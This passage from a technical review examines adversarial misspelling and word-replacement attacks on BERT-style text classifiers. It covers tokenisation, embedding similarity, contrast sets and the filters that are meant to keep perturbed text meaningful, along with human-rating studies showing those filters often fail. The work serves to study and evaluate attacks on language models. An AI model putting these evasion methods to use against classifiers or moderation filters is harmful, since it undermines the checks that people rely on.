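This is why Matthews and colleagues used both cosine similarity and Spearman correlation. In their test without context, RoBERTa, BLOOM and the smallest GPT-2 had low Spearman correlations, even though their average cosines were close to 1 for words of every token length. The cosines alone would suggest that misspellings hardly affect these models. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) supports the choice with tests on nineteen encoders, in which rank-based measures did better than cosine where a few dimensions dominated the embeddings.

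Similarly, the CoLeS paper's main results report similarities between 0.54 and 0.85 for RoBERTa, but an appendix reports a similarity of 1 for the same lexicon under every type of error. Li and colleagues do not explain the difference. They warn that scores from different models are not comparable, so BERT's 0.29 and RoBERTa's 0.54 do not show that RoBERTa is more robust to the errors.

Word frequency distorts cosine as well. *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2022) compared BERT's cosines with human ratings and found that cosine makes frequent words look less similar than people judge them to be, even when comparing two uses of the same word. A related study, *Frequency-based Distortions in Contextualized Word Embeddings* (2021), found that cosine understates similarity more when a word's vectors spread more widely across different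 sentences. Across the whole dataset, cosines and human ratings had a correlation of only 0.59.

Single-token words are mostly frequent ones, so some of their apparent sensitivity to misspelling could be due to their frequency rather than how they are tokenised. Matthews and colleagues did not compare single-token and multi-token words of equal frequency, which would have separated the two explanations.

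### Is the word's "semantic identity" lost?

Matthews and colleagues write that, even with 100 words of context, "40%-60% of a word's semantic identity is lost" when one letter changes. They seem to treat a Spearman correlation of about 0.5 as half of the meaning.

The claim would need a point of comparison, because a correlation is not a percentage. It could be compared with how far a word's vector moves when a synonym replaces the word, or when the same word appears in another sentence. Garí Soler and colleagues give a rough answer for the second case. For correctly spelled words that BERT keeps whole, the average cosine between the same word in two sentences was 0.62. For two forms of a word, such as "carry" and "carries", it was 0.54. Some of the pairs used the word in different senses, and the figures are cosines, not Spearman correlations. Still, they show that BERT's vectors move a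 long way without any misspelling.

Matthews and colleagues also draw a more cautious conclusion, that the vectors contain information unrelated to a word's meaning. Other research supports this by showing that token vectors pick up some information about spelling during pre-training, even though BERT's input does not include it. Itzhak and Levy (2021), in *Models In a Spelling Bee*, trained a small model to spell out tokens from their vectors alone. It spelled 31.8% of RoBERTa-Large's held-out tokens exactly, and 17.7% when the training examples excluded similar and related words. It spelled none correctly when given random vectors.

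The lower-case BERT base model shows the same effect more weakly. In *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, Sato and Sasano (2026) trained a classifier to predict from a token's vector whether the token contains a given letter. It was right 67.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

If a vector encodes a word's spelling as well as its meaning, changing the spelling should move the vector even if the model has recognised the word perfectly. In that case, we can't tell from the distance between two vectors how much of the movement is a loss of meaning.

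Another reason for doubt is that the study used only the final layer and averaged all the pieces. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) reports that generative models gather the meaning of a split or misspelled word at its last piece, where the whole word is easiest to recover around the fifteenth layer. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) also measures at the last piece. Averaging would mix the last piece's representation with those of earlier pieces, which contain less information about the whole word.

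*TokDrift* (2025) measured, at each layer of generative models for program code, how similar the representations were before and after changes to names and spacing. Similarity started near zero at the input, rose in the middle layers and fell again at the last one. A study that examines only the final layer may therefore miss the layers where the two versions are most alike.

These objections apply less clearly to BERT, which uses context from both directions, so a word's last piece has no special role. Garí Soler and colleagues found that averaging the pieces worked best of the methods they tried for BERT. They also found that the layer with the best similarity scores usually differed between split and unsplit words, and that scores for split words improved more across the layers. No single layer suits both spellings equally well, so it would be safer to report results for every layer.

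### From a moved vector to a wrong label

For an attacker, the movement of a word's vector matters only if it changes the label. In the CoLeS probe, lower similarity broadly goes with lower accuracy for BERT, but not always. Among stretched words that had lost all their original tokens, those with a single original token had lower similarity than those with several (0.24 compared with 0.34) but higher accuracy (54% compared with 47%). Only 2% of the stretched words were in the second group, so the 47% may rest on a small number of words.

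Guessing between two labels would give about 50% accuracy if the labels were balanced. Accuracy for words that lost their only token was 56%, not far above that, so the replacement pieces seem to carry little sentiment on average. If they regularly pointed to the opposite label, accuracy would fall well below 50%. This supports the earlier estimate that much of the harm comes from losing the word. However, the probe used ordinary errors, not ones an attacker had selected.

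*Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) gives more direct evidence, from generative models, that a misspelling can clearly shift a model's representation without causing a wrong answer. It recorded the models' internal vectors for questions with and without typing errors. From the average vector of clean questions that the model answered correctly, it drew one direction towards clean questions that the model got wrong and another towards misspelled questions. Misspelled questions shifted along the second direction whether or not the model answered them correctly.

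The same token change can also move two models by different amounts. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) compared two small generative models with the same tokeniser, so each misspelling produced the same tokens in both. The first model used ordinary token vectors, while the second built each token's vector from its bytes, so that similar spellings had similar vectors. The average cosine between the clean and misspelled versions was 0.857 for the first model and 0.879 for the second, and the second kept its original top prediction 8.2 percentage points more often. The test had only 110 pairs of prompts, but it illustrates that divergence measures the change in the input, not how the model processes it.

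For BERT-style models, divergence is a rough predictor. A misspelling that removes all of a word's tokens will usually move the word's vector further, and mislead a sentiment classifier more often, than one that leaves most of them in place. The prediction improves if it also accounts for how many pieces are added, where they are and which part of the word survives. An attacker would still have to query the classifier to find out whether a single misspelling changes the label.

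These results do not yet show whether the meaning changes for readers. Matthews and colleagues replaced letters at random and did not ask anyone whether the altered text was readable. Li and colleagues used rules to try to keep misspelled words recognisable, such as leaving the first and last letters unchanged, but they report no test with human readers. A person can still easily read "taaasty" as "tasty", although the misspelling removes the single token that represented the word in BERT's input.

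## Does a larger token change mean a larger change in meaning for a reader?

BERT's tokeniser splits the sentence "The two contenders are ready for the final match" into ten tokens. "Contenders" becomes `contender` and `##s`, and the other eight words are common enough to be single tokens. Misspelling "contenders" as "contelders" replaces its two tokens with three and leaves the other eight unchanged. The Jaccard distance (lost and added tokens as a share of all the tokens in either version) is 5/13, or about 0.38, but the meaning stays the same. Inserting "not" before "ready" reverses the meaning but adds only one token and removes none, so the distance is 1/11, or about 0.09.

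The table adds three more changes to the same sentence, with all distances calculated in the same way.

| Change | Character edit distance | Jaccard distance | Effect on the meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| "contenders" split into single letters, text unchanged | 0 | 10/19 = 0.53 | None |
| contenders → contelders | 1 | 5/13 = 0.38 | None, if the reader recognises the word |
| ready → prepared | 5 | 2/11 = 0.18 | Hardly any |
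| two → ten | 2 | 2/11 = 0.18 | A different number |
| "not" inserted | 4 | 1/11 = 0.09 | Reversed |

The changes that matter least to a reader have the largest token distances here, so a larger token change doesn't always mean a larger change in meaning. Five hand-picked changes can't show how often this happens.

### The same text in different tokens

If only the segmentation changes, the reader sees the same text, so the meaning can't change. An attacker can't do this to BERT by typing, but researchers who run a model themselves can give it any segmentation.

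Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Broken Tokens?* with three generative models that had been trained on requests and good responses (instruction tuning). They used 20 benchmarks, including school science questions, arithmetic and general knowledge. They split one version of each prompt at random, more finely than the canonical segmentation, and another into single characters. The table shows the average share of its normal performance that each model kept.

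| Model | Random segmentation | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

These averages include some large losses. On one set of easy science questions, splitting the text into characters lowered OLMo-2's accuracy from 85.4% to 36.4%. Qwen-2.5 lost only 3.6 points on the same questions.

Zheng and colleagues also varied how finely they split the text, and the models' performance generally fell as the number of tokens rose. The size of the token change therefore predicted performance even though the meaning of the text never changed, so a correlation between token change and model errors is not evidence that meaning has changed.

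Some unusual segmentations improved performance. Llama-3.1 normally groups the digits of a long number in threes from the left, so 1000000 becomes "100", "000", "0". Grouping them from the right, as in 1,000,000, raised its accuracy on sums with ten-digit numbers from 36.5% to 70.2%.

The models seem to treat an odd segmentation much like a misspelling. Before instruction tuning, they produced garbled text such as "haviin" when prompts were split into characters. Zheng and colleagues conclude that these models understood the prompts but responded as if imitating spelling mistakes in them, though there were none. Instruction tuning largely fixed this, because it trains a model to answer a prompt without copying its style.

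Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, extended the test to 27 languages and six tasks. Random segmentation lowered the average score of Llama-3.1-8B by 24%, Qwen3-8B by 11% and Gemma-3-12B by 10%. Splitting the text into single characters lowered their scores by 41%, 16% and 21%, respectively. Scores fell more in languages whose words normally split into more tokens.

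Ghosh and Jyothi found a similar pattern within English. They modelled the odds that Llama, Qwen or Gemma would answer a science question correctly after a change in segmentation, controlling for whether the model did so with the normal segmentation. The coefficient for tokens per word under the normal segmentation was −1.11. If the predictor is in its original units, an extra 0.1 tokens per word multiplies the odds by e^(−0.111), or about 0.9.

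All of these are generative models much larger than BERT, so the percentages do not show how much accuracy a BERT-style classifier would keep. Zheng and colleagues also attribute most of the robustness to instruction tuning, which BERT has not had.

### Small changes that alter the meaning

The opposite case, a small edit that changes the correct label, is the basis of contrast sets. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, proposed that the people who build a dataset should edit some of its test texts by hand, changing as little as possible but usually changing the correct label. They did this for ten datasets. Three of their edits replace a single word:

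| Task | Edit | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Is an argument for or against a claim? | The claim that uniforms should be "worn" at school → "banned" | Against → for |
| Which event came first? | "once she was picked" → "before she was picked" | Before → after |
| Does a caption fit two photographs? | "Two" dogs → "Three" dogs | True → false |

Sentiment can take more edits to reverse. In one IMDb film review, the editors had to change several phrases, turning a "promising" premise into a "perfect" one and a film that "fails miserably" into one that succeeds. Long reviews often express their verdict more than once, so changing a single word may not change the overall label.

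Gardner and colleagues define a contrast set formally as a sample from the labelled texts near an original text x:

{(x′, y′) : d(x, x′) < ε}

Here y′ is the correct label of the changed text x′, d is a measure of distance and ε is a limit on it. They considered formal distances for d but relied on expert judgement, because each changed text had to be similar to the original but different in a way that mattered. A count of changed tokens measures only the similarity.

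"Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets" describes adversarial examples as almost the opposite of contrast sets, because a contrast edit changes the correct label and the classifier's prediction should change with it. Models did up to 25% worse on the contrast sets than on the original tests. A good classifier has to ignore a misspelling like "contelders" but respond to "not", so training it to ignore every small token change would probably make it less vulnerable to misspellings but more likely to miss small edits that change the meaning.

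Reordering the same tokens can also change the meaning. Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019), in *PAWS*, collected 108,463 sentence pairs that share most of their words, and had people judge whether the two sentences in each pair meant the same thing. One example pairs flights from New York to Florida with flights from Florida to New York. The Jaccard distance between these is 0 because it ignores order. The token edit distance is 4 if each word is one token, but it would also be 4 for four substitutions that preserve the meaning.

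### Inflection and derivation

Changes to a word's form fall between misspellings and reversals of meaning. Inflection changes a word's grammatical form, as in "danced" and "dancing". Derivation makes a new word from an old one, as in "unbiased" from "biased". Related forms share part of their meaning, so one might expect them to share tokens.

A larger token change often doesn't mean a larger change in meaning. Tan, Joty and colleagues point out in *Mind Your Inflections!* that BERT has separate single tokens for "danced" and "dancing", and for "take" and "took". Changing one form to the other replaces the word's only token, just as replacing it with an unrelated word would.

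People usually understand sentences with non-standard inflections, which are common in second-language English and in some dialects. But an attack that changes only inflections lowered BERT's accuracy from 83.4% to 58.7% on MNLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another. Some changes of inflection do change the meaning for a reader. "The bank was insolvent" and "the bank is insolvent" differ by one token, and one could be true while the other is false.

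*Superbizarre Is Not Superb* (Hofmann, Pierrehumbert and Schütze, 2021) tested whether it matters where the tokeniser splits a derived word. BERT was given derived words without context and trained to predict either their topic or their sentiment, based on the Amazon reviews in which they appeared. One version split the words with WordPiece, and a second used the same vocabulary but split them into stems and affixes (prefixes and suffixes). Two more versions hid either the affixes or the stem. The table gives F1 scores, averaged over 20 training runs.

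| What BERT received | Amazon, sentiment | Research papers, topic | Reddit, topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| WordPiece tokens | 0.624 | 0.700 | 0.664 |
| Stem and affixes | 0.639 | 0.723 | 0.701 |
| Stem only | 0.573 | 0.697 | 0.684 |
| Affixes only | 0.539 | 0.603 | 0.596 |

Splitting words into meaningful parts improved all three scores, though only by 0.015 to 0.037. The improvement came from rare and moderately common words. For words that occurred more than 500 times, WordPiece did about as well or better, probably because BERT had learned what those sequences of pieces meant.

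BERT classified topics about as well from stems alone as from all the WordPiece tokens, or better, so the stem carried most of the information about topic. It did clearly worse on sentiment with only the stems, because an affix can reverse a stem's sentiment. Adding "un" makes "amusing" negative and "biased" positive. Two words that share a stem are therefore likely to share a topic but may have opposite sentiments.

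Tokens can also overlap by accident. WordPiece splits "overseasoned" into `overseas` and `##oned`. By Jaccard distance, this makes the word closer to "overseas" (0.5) than to "seasoned" (1), with which it shares no tokens. With the WordPiece split, BERT gave "overseasoned" an average probability of 0.22 of being negative, compared with 0.96 when it received `over`, a hyphen and `seasoned`. Hofmann and colleagues picked this word as one of the most extreme cases, but WordPiece often breaks up stems. It did so in about 90% of words with a prefix and about 50% of words with a suffix, averaged over the different prefixes and suffixes.

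A token that survives the change is therefore good evidence of shared meaning only when it is a meaningful part of the word, and none of the token measures account for this.

### Token overlap in ordinary sentence pairs

The best evidence for a link between tokens and meaning comes from pairs of ordinary sentences, in which people have rated how close the meanings are. Abdalla, Vishnubhotla and Mohammad (2021), in *What Makes Sentences Semantically Related?*, collected such ratings for 5,500 English pairs from book reviews, tweets, image captions and other sources. They measured the overlap between the sets of words X and Y in each pair with the Dice coefficient:

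Dice = 2 × (number of words in both) ÷ (number of words in X + number of words in Y)

The Spearman correlation between word overlap (Dice) and human ratings was 0.57. Jaccard distance on the same words would give −0.57, because it equals 1 − Dice ÷ (2 − Dice), which reverses the ranking.

Other datasets give similar results. In *SemEval-2017 Task 1*, a competition for programs that rate sentence similarity, Cer, Diab and colleagues (2017) used a word-overlap baseline whose average correlation with human ratings was 0.54, which would have placed it 23rd among 44 entries. This average includes Arabic and Spanish pairs, as well as pairs that mix two languages and were machine-translated first. *Tübingen-CL at SemEval-2024 Task 1* (2024) reports a Spearman correlation of 0.59 for English, or 0.60 when it counts only content words such as nouns and verbs.

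How closely surface wording tracks meaning depends heavily on the material. In *MedSTS* (2018), a simple comparison of surface wording correlated with human ratings at 0.48 to 0.85 on four general English datasets, and at 0.61 on clinical notes.

These studies count words, and counting subword tokens might give somewhat different figures. But most common words are single tokens, so the results would probably be similar for correctly spelled text.

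Abdalla and colleagues also asked about relatedness, which is broader than similarity. "Night" and "day" are closely related, as Cer and colleagues note, but they don't mean the same thing. High overlap may therefore show that two sentences share a subject, but not that they make the same claim about it. A shared subject may be enough to preserve the true label in an attack on a topic classifier, but often isn't when the classifier judges sentiment or credibility.

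### Why the link breaks down for attacks

In ordinary writing, people mostly use different words because they have different things to say, which is why the overlap between two texts is related to how similar their meanings are. A misspelling instead changes the tokens because the new string isn't in the vocabulary.

Attacks also produce a much narrower range of pairs. Ordinary datasets include sentences with hardly a word in common, and Abdalla and colleagues deliberately selected pairs with varying overlap. An attack usually changes only a few words, so nearly all of its pairs have high overlap. If overlap and meaning have a correlation of r across all pairs, and the standard deviation of overlap shrinks to a fraction u of its former size, the correlation becomes

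r′ = u r ÷ √(1 − r² + u² r²)

This standard formula assumes a straight-line relationship with even scatter around it. With r = 0.54 and u = 0.25, r′ is about 0.16, so most of the correlation would disappear even if nothing else about the pairs changed.

Four pairs of closely worded sentences from Cer and colleagues show how changes in wording relate to human ratings of similarity in meaning. The ratings run from 0 for completely different meanings to 5 for the same meaning. The Jaccard distances are calculated on words, ignoring punctuation.

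| Sentence pair | Jaccard distance | Human rating |
|---|---|---|
| There is a cook preparing food. / A cook is making food. | 0.43 | 5.0 |
| A girl in water without goggles or a swimming cap. / A girl in water, with goggles and swimming cap. | 0.42 | 3.0 |
| A man is carrying a canoe with a dog. / A dog is carrying a man in a canoe. | 0.20 | 1.8 |
| The kids are at the theater watching a movie. / it is picture day for the boys | 0.93 | 0.2 |

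The last pair shares one word, and its large distance fits its low rating. Among the other three, the pair with the smallest distance has the lowest rating. Cer and colleagues chose these pairs because good systems had trouble with them, so the pairs are not typical. But an attacker also looks for texts that a system gets wrong.

Peng, Li and Zhao (2021), in *Contextualized Semantic Distance between Highly Overlapped Texts*, found the same weakness in a model's vectors. They selected STS-B sentence pairs whose shared words, in the same order, made up at least 80% of the shorter sentence. The cosine similarity of RoBERTa's sentence vectors correlated at only 0.21 with the human ratings, and the correlation became negative when they required more overlap. This is indirect evidence about token counts, but it shows that a general measure of similarity may be a poor guide to meaning when most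 of the text is the same.

Selection can also mislead a classifier that has learned to rely on overlap. In a collection of question pairs from Quora, questions that share many words usually mean the same thing. *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples* (2019) reports that BERT, trained on those pairs, correctly judged 91.3% of the Quora test pairs but only 32.2% of PAWS pairs, which Zhang and colleagues built so that high overlap would not reveal the answer.

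An attacker's selection could even reverse the correlation. Suppose an attack uses both misspellings, which change many tokens but not the meaning, and word replacements, some of which change one token and alter the meaning. Across the whole set, larger token changes would then go with smaller changes in meaning, as in the table at the start of this section.

A filter that removed every text with a changed meaning would prevent this, but it would also leave no differences in meaning to correlate with token change. Real attacks let many such texts through. In *Towards Explainable Evaluation Metrics for Natural Language Generation* (2022), human judges assessed texts from three word-replacement attacks, including BERT-Attack and TextFooler, on programs that score translations. On average, they considered only about 9% of the altered translations as adequate as the originals. The figure may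 be lower than it would be for sentiment, since a translation can become less accurate without changing its overall sentiment.

### What human ratings of attacks show so far

No published study appears to have correlated subword divergence with human ratings of meaning on adversarial pairs. *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (2019), which covers attacks on translation programs, comes closest. Michel, Li and colleagues collected human similarity ratings for 900 pairs of original and altered French sentences. The pairs were split equally among three kinds of change: replacing words without restriction, replacing a word with one of the ten words with the nearest vectors, and swapping letters inside a word.

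They then compared the ratings with three automatic measures of overlap. BLEU counts matching sequences of whole words, METEOR also recognises synonyms and shared stems, and chrF counts matching sequences of characters. chrF agreed with the human ratings significantly better than the other two.

This result makes sense for misspellings. When "Pourquoi" becomes "Puorquoi", BLEU counts the whole word as a mismatch, while chrF still gives credit for the matching letters at the end. Subword divergence also counts the whole word as changed if the word is a single token. The result suggests that a character measure would match human ratings better than a token measure.

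But the 900 pairs mix different kinds of edit. Swapping letters usually keeps more of the text's characters in place than replacing a word does, and it is also more likely to preserve the meaning. Some of chrF's advantage may therefore come from separating misspellings from word replacements. The advantage does not necessarily show that chrF distinguishes harmless misspellings from confusing ones.

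Other researchers have compared tokenisation with how people read correctly spelled words. *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance* (2026) uses a measure called chunkability:

chunkability = 1 − (number of tokens ÷ number of characters)

The chunkability of "contenders" is 1 − 2/10, or 0.8. The paper compares chunkability with how quickly and accurately people recognised 28,730 English words in the British Lexicon Project. It cites earlier work in which WordPiece and BPE matched human behaviour better than Unigram.

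*Words, Subwords, and Morphemes* (2023) tested how well surprisal predicts reading times. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability that a language model gives a word in its context. It predicted reading times about equally well with different tokenisers. With BPE, however, surprisal rose sharply when a word was split into two pieces, then stayed about the same for three or four. The paper describes this as less realistic than the pattern for meaningful word parts, and advises caution about using such tokenisers to study human reading.

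Both papers are about the effort of recognising or reading a word. A reader may take longer to read "contelders" and still understand it perfectly, so neither result could replace ratings of meaning.

### How to test it directly

A direct test would compare misspellings that are equally large for a reader but differ in their effect on the tokens. It could run as follows:

1. Take sentences that a BERT classifier labels correctly, from a sentiment set such as SST-2 and a topic set such as AG-News, and choose one important word in each.
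2. Generate every misspelling that replaces one letter of the word, apart from the first and last. A ten-letter word has 8 × 25 = 200 of them, all at a character edit distance of one.
3. Discard real words and run WordPiece on the rest.
4. Keep the misspelling with the smallest token change and the one with the largest, choosing letters as close together in the word as possible.
5. Show the two versions to different readers and compare their responses.

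Using the same word twice rules out differences between words in frequency, length and importance. The position of the letter may affect both how easily people recognise the word and how WordPiece splits it, so it also needs attention. For single-token words, whose Jaccard distance is always 1, the comparison would have to use token edit distance.

One group of readers should see only the altered text, label it and write down the word they think was intended, because anyone who sees "contenders" next to "contelders" knows at once which word the writer meant. Another group can compare the two versions and rate how similar their meanings are.

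Michel and colleagues offer a six-level scale for such ratings, from 0 (completely different or meaningless) to 5 (essentially the same, and both sentences well formed). The top two levels differ only in how natural the language is, so a misspelled sentence might score a point lower even if its meaning hasn't changed. Asking about readability separately would avoid this.

Abdalla and colleagues used an alternative called best-worst scaling. Each reader sees four sentence pairs and picks the pair closest in meaning and the pair least close. A pair's score is the share of times readers chose it as closest minus the share of times they chose it as least close. When Abdalla and colleagues split their responses into two halves, the scores from the halves had a correlation of 0.84. The method needs about twice as many sets of four as there are sentence pairs.

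Similarity ratings alone would not be enough. The sentences with and without goggles received a 3 out of 5, although they contradict each other. If the classifier's task were to check a claim about goggles, that moderate rating would not show that the correct label had reversed. Readers should therefore also do the classifier's task. If the task is to judge credibility, they should say both what the text claims and how much they trust it, since a spelling mistake might lower their trust without affecting their understanding.

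The same procedure could cover synonyms, antonyms, changed numbers, negation and inflection, but each kind of edit needs its own analysis. Combining them could produce a correlation that reflects only the mix of edits. Some kinds also vary little in how much they change the tokens. Inserting "not", for example, always adds one token, so the test could only compare it with other one-token insertions, such as "now".

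For misspellings, the main result would be the average difference in ratings between the two versions of each word. About 785 words would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation at the usual 5% significance level. The classifier should label the same texts. If its accuracy fell more for the misspellings with large token changes while readers understood both versions equally well, the size of the token change would measure difficulty for the classifier but not for readers.

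## Which filters keep a perturbed text readable and its meaning intact?

An attack may test dozens of candidates for each text, too many for people to read, so researchers use filters, which are automatic rules that reject a candidate if it seems to differ too much from the original. *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) divides them into two stages: limits on which changes an attack may try, and limits on how far the changed text may be from the original.

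The common filters measure the size of the edit, the grammar, or the distance between two vectors. These are all indirect measures of readability and meaning, and each may not reflect what a reader would understand.

### Counting characters and words

The simplest filters limit the character edit distance or the share of words changed, but the limits vary widely. Charmer's standard form allows ten edits per text on SST-2, while BERT-Attack can replace up to 40% of the words.

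Even a limit of one edit per word allows changes of meaning. *Perturbations in the Wild* (Le, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of "dumb", which becomes "dub" when it loses one letter. The same limit rejects "dirrrty", which is easy to read but two edits away from "dirty". Limiting the share of words changed is no better, because replacing "two" with "ten" in a nine-word sentence changes the meaning but only 11% of the words.

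### Keeping the ends of a word

Research on reading suggests that people recognise a misspelled word more easily when its first and last letters are intact. Many character-level attacks therefore edit only the middle of a word and leave short words alone. The stricter version of Charmer, for instance, skips words with fewer than four letters.

These rules accept "garage" for "garbage", a change that Le and colleagues list among TextBugger's results, because it deletes only one letter from the middle of a seven-letter word. The rules also reject some harmless errors, such as "inspird" for "inspire" and "abd" for "and". A dictionary check would catch "garage".

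### Grammar and fluency

A grammar filter runs a checker on the original and perturbed texts and rejects the perturbed one if it has more errors. Morris and colleagues used LanguageTool, a free checker with thousands of hand-written rules.

Other filters use a language model to test whether a new word fits its context. Morris (2020), in *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples*, used GPT-2 and accepted a replacement only if

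log p(old word) − log p(new word) < 2.0

where p is the word's probability in that position. Since e² is about 7.4, the new word may be up to 7.4 times less probable than the old one. If the old word has a probability of 1%, a replacement with 0.2% passes and one with 0.1% fails. A related measure, perplexity, covers the whole text. It is e raised to the average negative log-probability per token, so a low value means that the text is predictable.

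Fluent text can still have the wrong meaning. Morris's filter accepted "Two women are standing down" as a replacement for "Two men are sitting down". A misspelled film review that begins "gaced with the kind of social texture" is easy to understand, but a spelling rule would flag "gaced", and a language model would likely give it a very low probability. A strict filter of either kind would therefore reject nearly every character-level attack, whether or not people could read the text.

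### Similarity of words and sentences

Filters that check whether meaning is preserved compare vectors. Synonym attacks often use counter-fitted word vectors, which researchers have adjusted so that synonyms are close together and antonyms far apart. TextFooler accepts a new word if the cosine similarity between its vector and the original word's vector is at least 0.5.

TextFooler also compares the whole texts with the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE), a model that turns a sentence into a single vector. Its official threshold is an angular similarity of 0.841, where

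angular similarity = 1 − (angle between the vectors in radians ÷ π)

This corresponds to a cosine of 0.878. The sentence about the two women has a cosine of 0.93 with the original, so it would pass.

That example is not unusual. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) replaced words with synonyms, antonyms and other kinds of word, and measured how sentence similarity changed. The scores for antonyms closely followed those for synonyms. Attacks often set the similarity threshold at about 0.85 or lower, and the paper casts doubt on whether any threshold on this measure could separate valid replacements from invalid ones.

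The filter is still weaker on long texts, because one word has less influence on the text's vector. Suppose a text's vector were the average of its word vectors, all of length one and at right angles to each other. Replacing one word in n would then give a cosine of (n − 1) ÷ n between the original and perturbed texts, which is 0.90 for ten words and 0.98 for fifty. Real encoders are more complicated, but Morris notes the same tendency.

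BERTScore, which GBDA uses in its loss, compares texts token by token, so it might catch a single word replaced by its opposite better than USE does. Morris tested this by attacking the filters, replacing at least three words with antonyms while trying to keep the similarity score high. He then compared how many of these texts each filter let through with how many successful synonym attacks it let through.

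Morris varied the threshold from 0.75 to 1, or from 0.5 to 1 for SST-2, and summarised the results in a score between 0 and 1. A high score means a filter admits many synonym attacks before it admits many antonym attacks. USE scored between 0.38 and 0.73, and BERTScore between 0.29 and 0.59. USE did better in all nine combinations of dataset and victim model, though in one by only 0.001. Morris calls BERTScore "nearly ineffectual" as a filter, which seems too strong given how close some of the scores are, but the results give no reason to prefer BERTScore to USE.

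### When the filter has the same weakness as the victim

Morris points out that a filter based on a language model can also be attacked. When a text changes the victim model's label and passes the filter, either model may be wrong. The sentence about the two women came from a test of whether one sentence follows from another. The victim model changed its answer from "entailment" to "contradiction". This was correct because the new sentence contradicted the premise. The filter was wrong, but a normal evaluation would have counted the error as the victim's.

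A filter that reads subwords may score a misspelling as a large change in meaning where a reader sees a typing error, because the filter receives the same broken pieces as the victim classifier. Le and colleagues similarly argue that sentence encoders are unsuitable for filtering character-level attacks, because strings such as "mor0ns" differ too much from the encoders' training text.

In *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*, Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025) altered film reviews with four attacks: Pruthi and colleagues' attack, which misspells words, and three that replace them. They scored the altered reviews with several automatic measures, including BLEURT, a BERT-based measure trained to predict human ratings, and BLEU, which measures word overlap.

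| Attack | BLEU | BERTScore | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pruthi and colleagues' misspellings | 0.869 | 0.985 | 0.126 |
| GeneticAttack | 0.752 | 0.985 | 0.489 |
| TextFooler | 0.827 | 0.986 | 0.448 |
| BAE | 0.838 | 0.984 | 0.159 |

The misspelled reviews have the highest BLEU score, so they probably contain the fewest changed words, yet they have the lowest BLEURT score. A filter that required a BLEURT score of 0.3 would reject the average misspelled review and accept the average TextFooler review. BERTScore hardly distinguishes the attacks. Tonni and colleagues did not ask people to rate the meaning of these texts, so the table can't show exactly how wrong BLEURT is. But replacing "graced" with "gaced" plainly changes the meaning less than replacing it with "complied", as TextFooler did.

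### Setting the thresholds by human judgement

Morris and colleagues asked people how strongly they agreed that altered texts preserved the original meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They wanted an average of at least 4. Film and business reviews altered by TextFooler averaged 3.28, and film reviews altered by GeneticAttack averaged 2.70.

Earlier studies often asked people whether the original and perturbed texts were similar, but people may call two long texts similar because only a few words differ, even if those words reverse the meaning.

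LanguageTool detected more grammatical errors in 38% of the altered texts than in their originals. The share was 50% for TextFooler and 32% for GeneticAttack. Many of the errors were ones that people rarely make. "A" or "an" before a plural, as in "a grates, lanky flick", appeared 294 times in 3,115 altered texts and 20 times in the originals.

Morris and colleagues then looked for thresholds at which people would agree the meaning was the same. They arrived at 0.9 for word similarity and 0.98 for sentence similarity, and added a rule against new grammatical errors. They kept TextFooler's search method. The table shows the effect on attacks against BERT.

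| | IMDb | Yelp | MR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning preserved (1–5), usual filters | 3.41 | 3.05 | 3.37 |
| Meaning preserved (1–5), stricter filters | 4.06 | 3.94 | 4.18 |
| Attack success, usual filters | 85.0% | 93.2% | 86.6% |
| Attack success, stricter filters | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% |

Attack success fell by 71 to 88 percentage points on these datasets and two others. The word-similarity threshold caused most of the drop. Removing it raised success on MR from 10.6% to 52.9%, while removing the sentence threshold raised it to 28.7% and removing the grammar check raised it to 11.6%.

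The low success rates suggest that BERT is fairly robust to close synonyms, but they may also be low because the filters rejected good candidates. One of Morris's examples replaces "however" with "still" and "disgust" with "horror" in a film review. He counts it as preserving the meaning, but its sentence similarity is 0.96, so the 0.98 threshold would reject it.

### How many word replacements are valid?

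Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) judged four word-replacement attacks even more harshly in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*. They attacked BERT classifiers on AG-News and Yelp, then asked crowd workers how far they agreed that individual replacements preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 5 meant "somewhat agree". The workers rated 100 replacements per attack, each shown in a short stretch of text with the changed word highlighted.

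| Attack | Main filters | Average rating | Rated above 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Word similarity 0.5, sentence similarity 0.878 | 3.47 | 24% |
| PWWS | Synonyms from WordNet, no similarity threshold | 2.70 | 13% |
| BERT-Attack | Sentence similarity 0.2, at most 40% of words | 2.55 | 7% |
| BAE | Sentence similarity 0.936 | 1.85 | 3% |

BAE has the strictest sentence threshold but the worst ratings. It takes its candidate replacements from BERT's predictions for a hidden word, and a word that fits the sentence may not mean the same as the one it replaces.

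Hauser and colleagues estimate that between 96% and 99% of the successful attacks did not preserve the meaning. They did not count this directly, because people rated single replacements and not whole texts. They called an attack valid only if every replacement in it was valid, and estimated the share of valid attacks as

P(valid attack) ≈ Σ P(i words changed) × P(valid replacement)ⁱ

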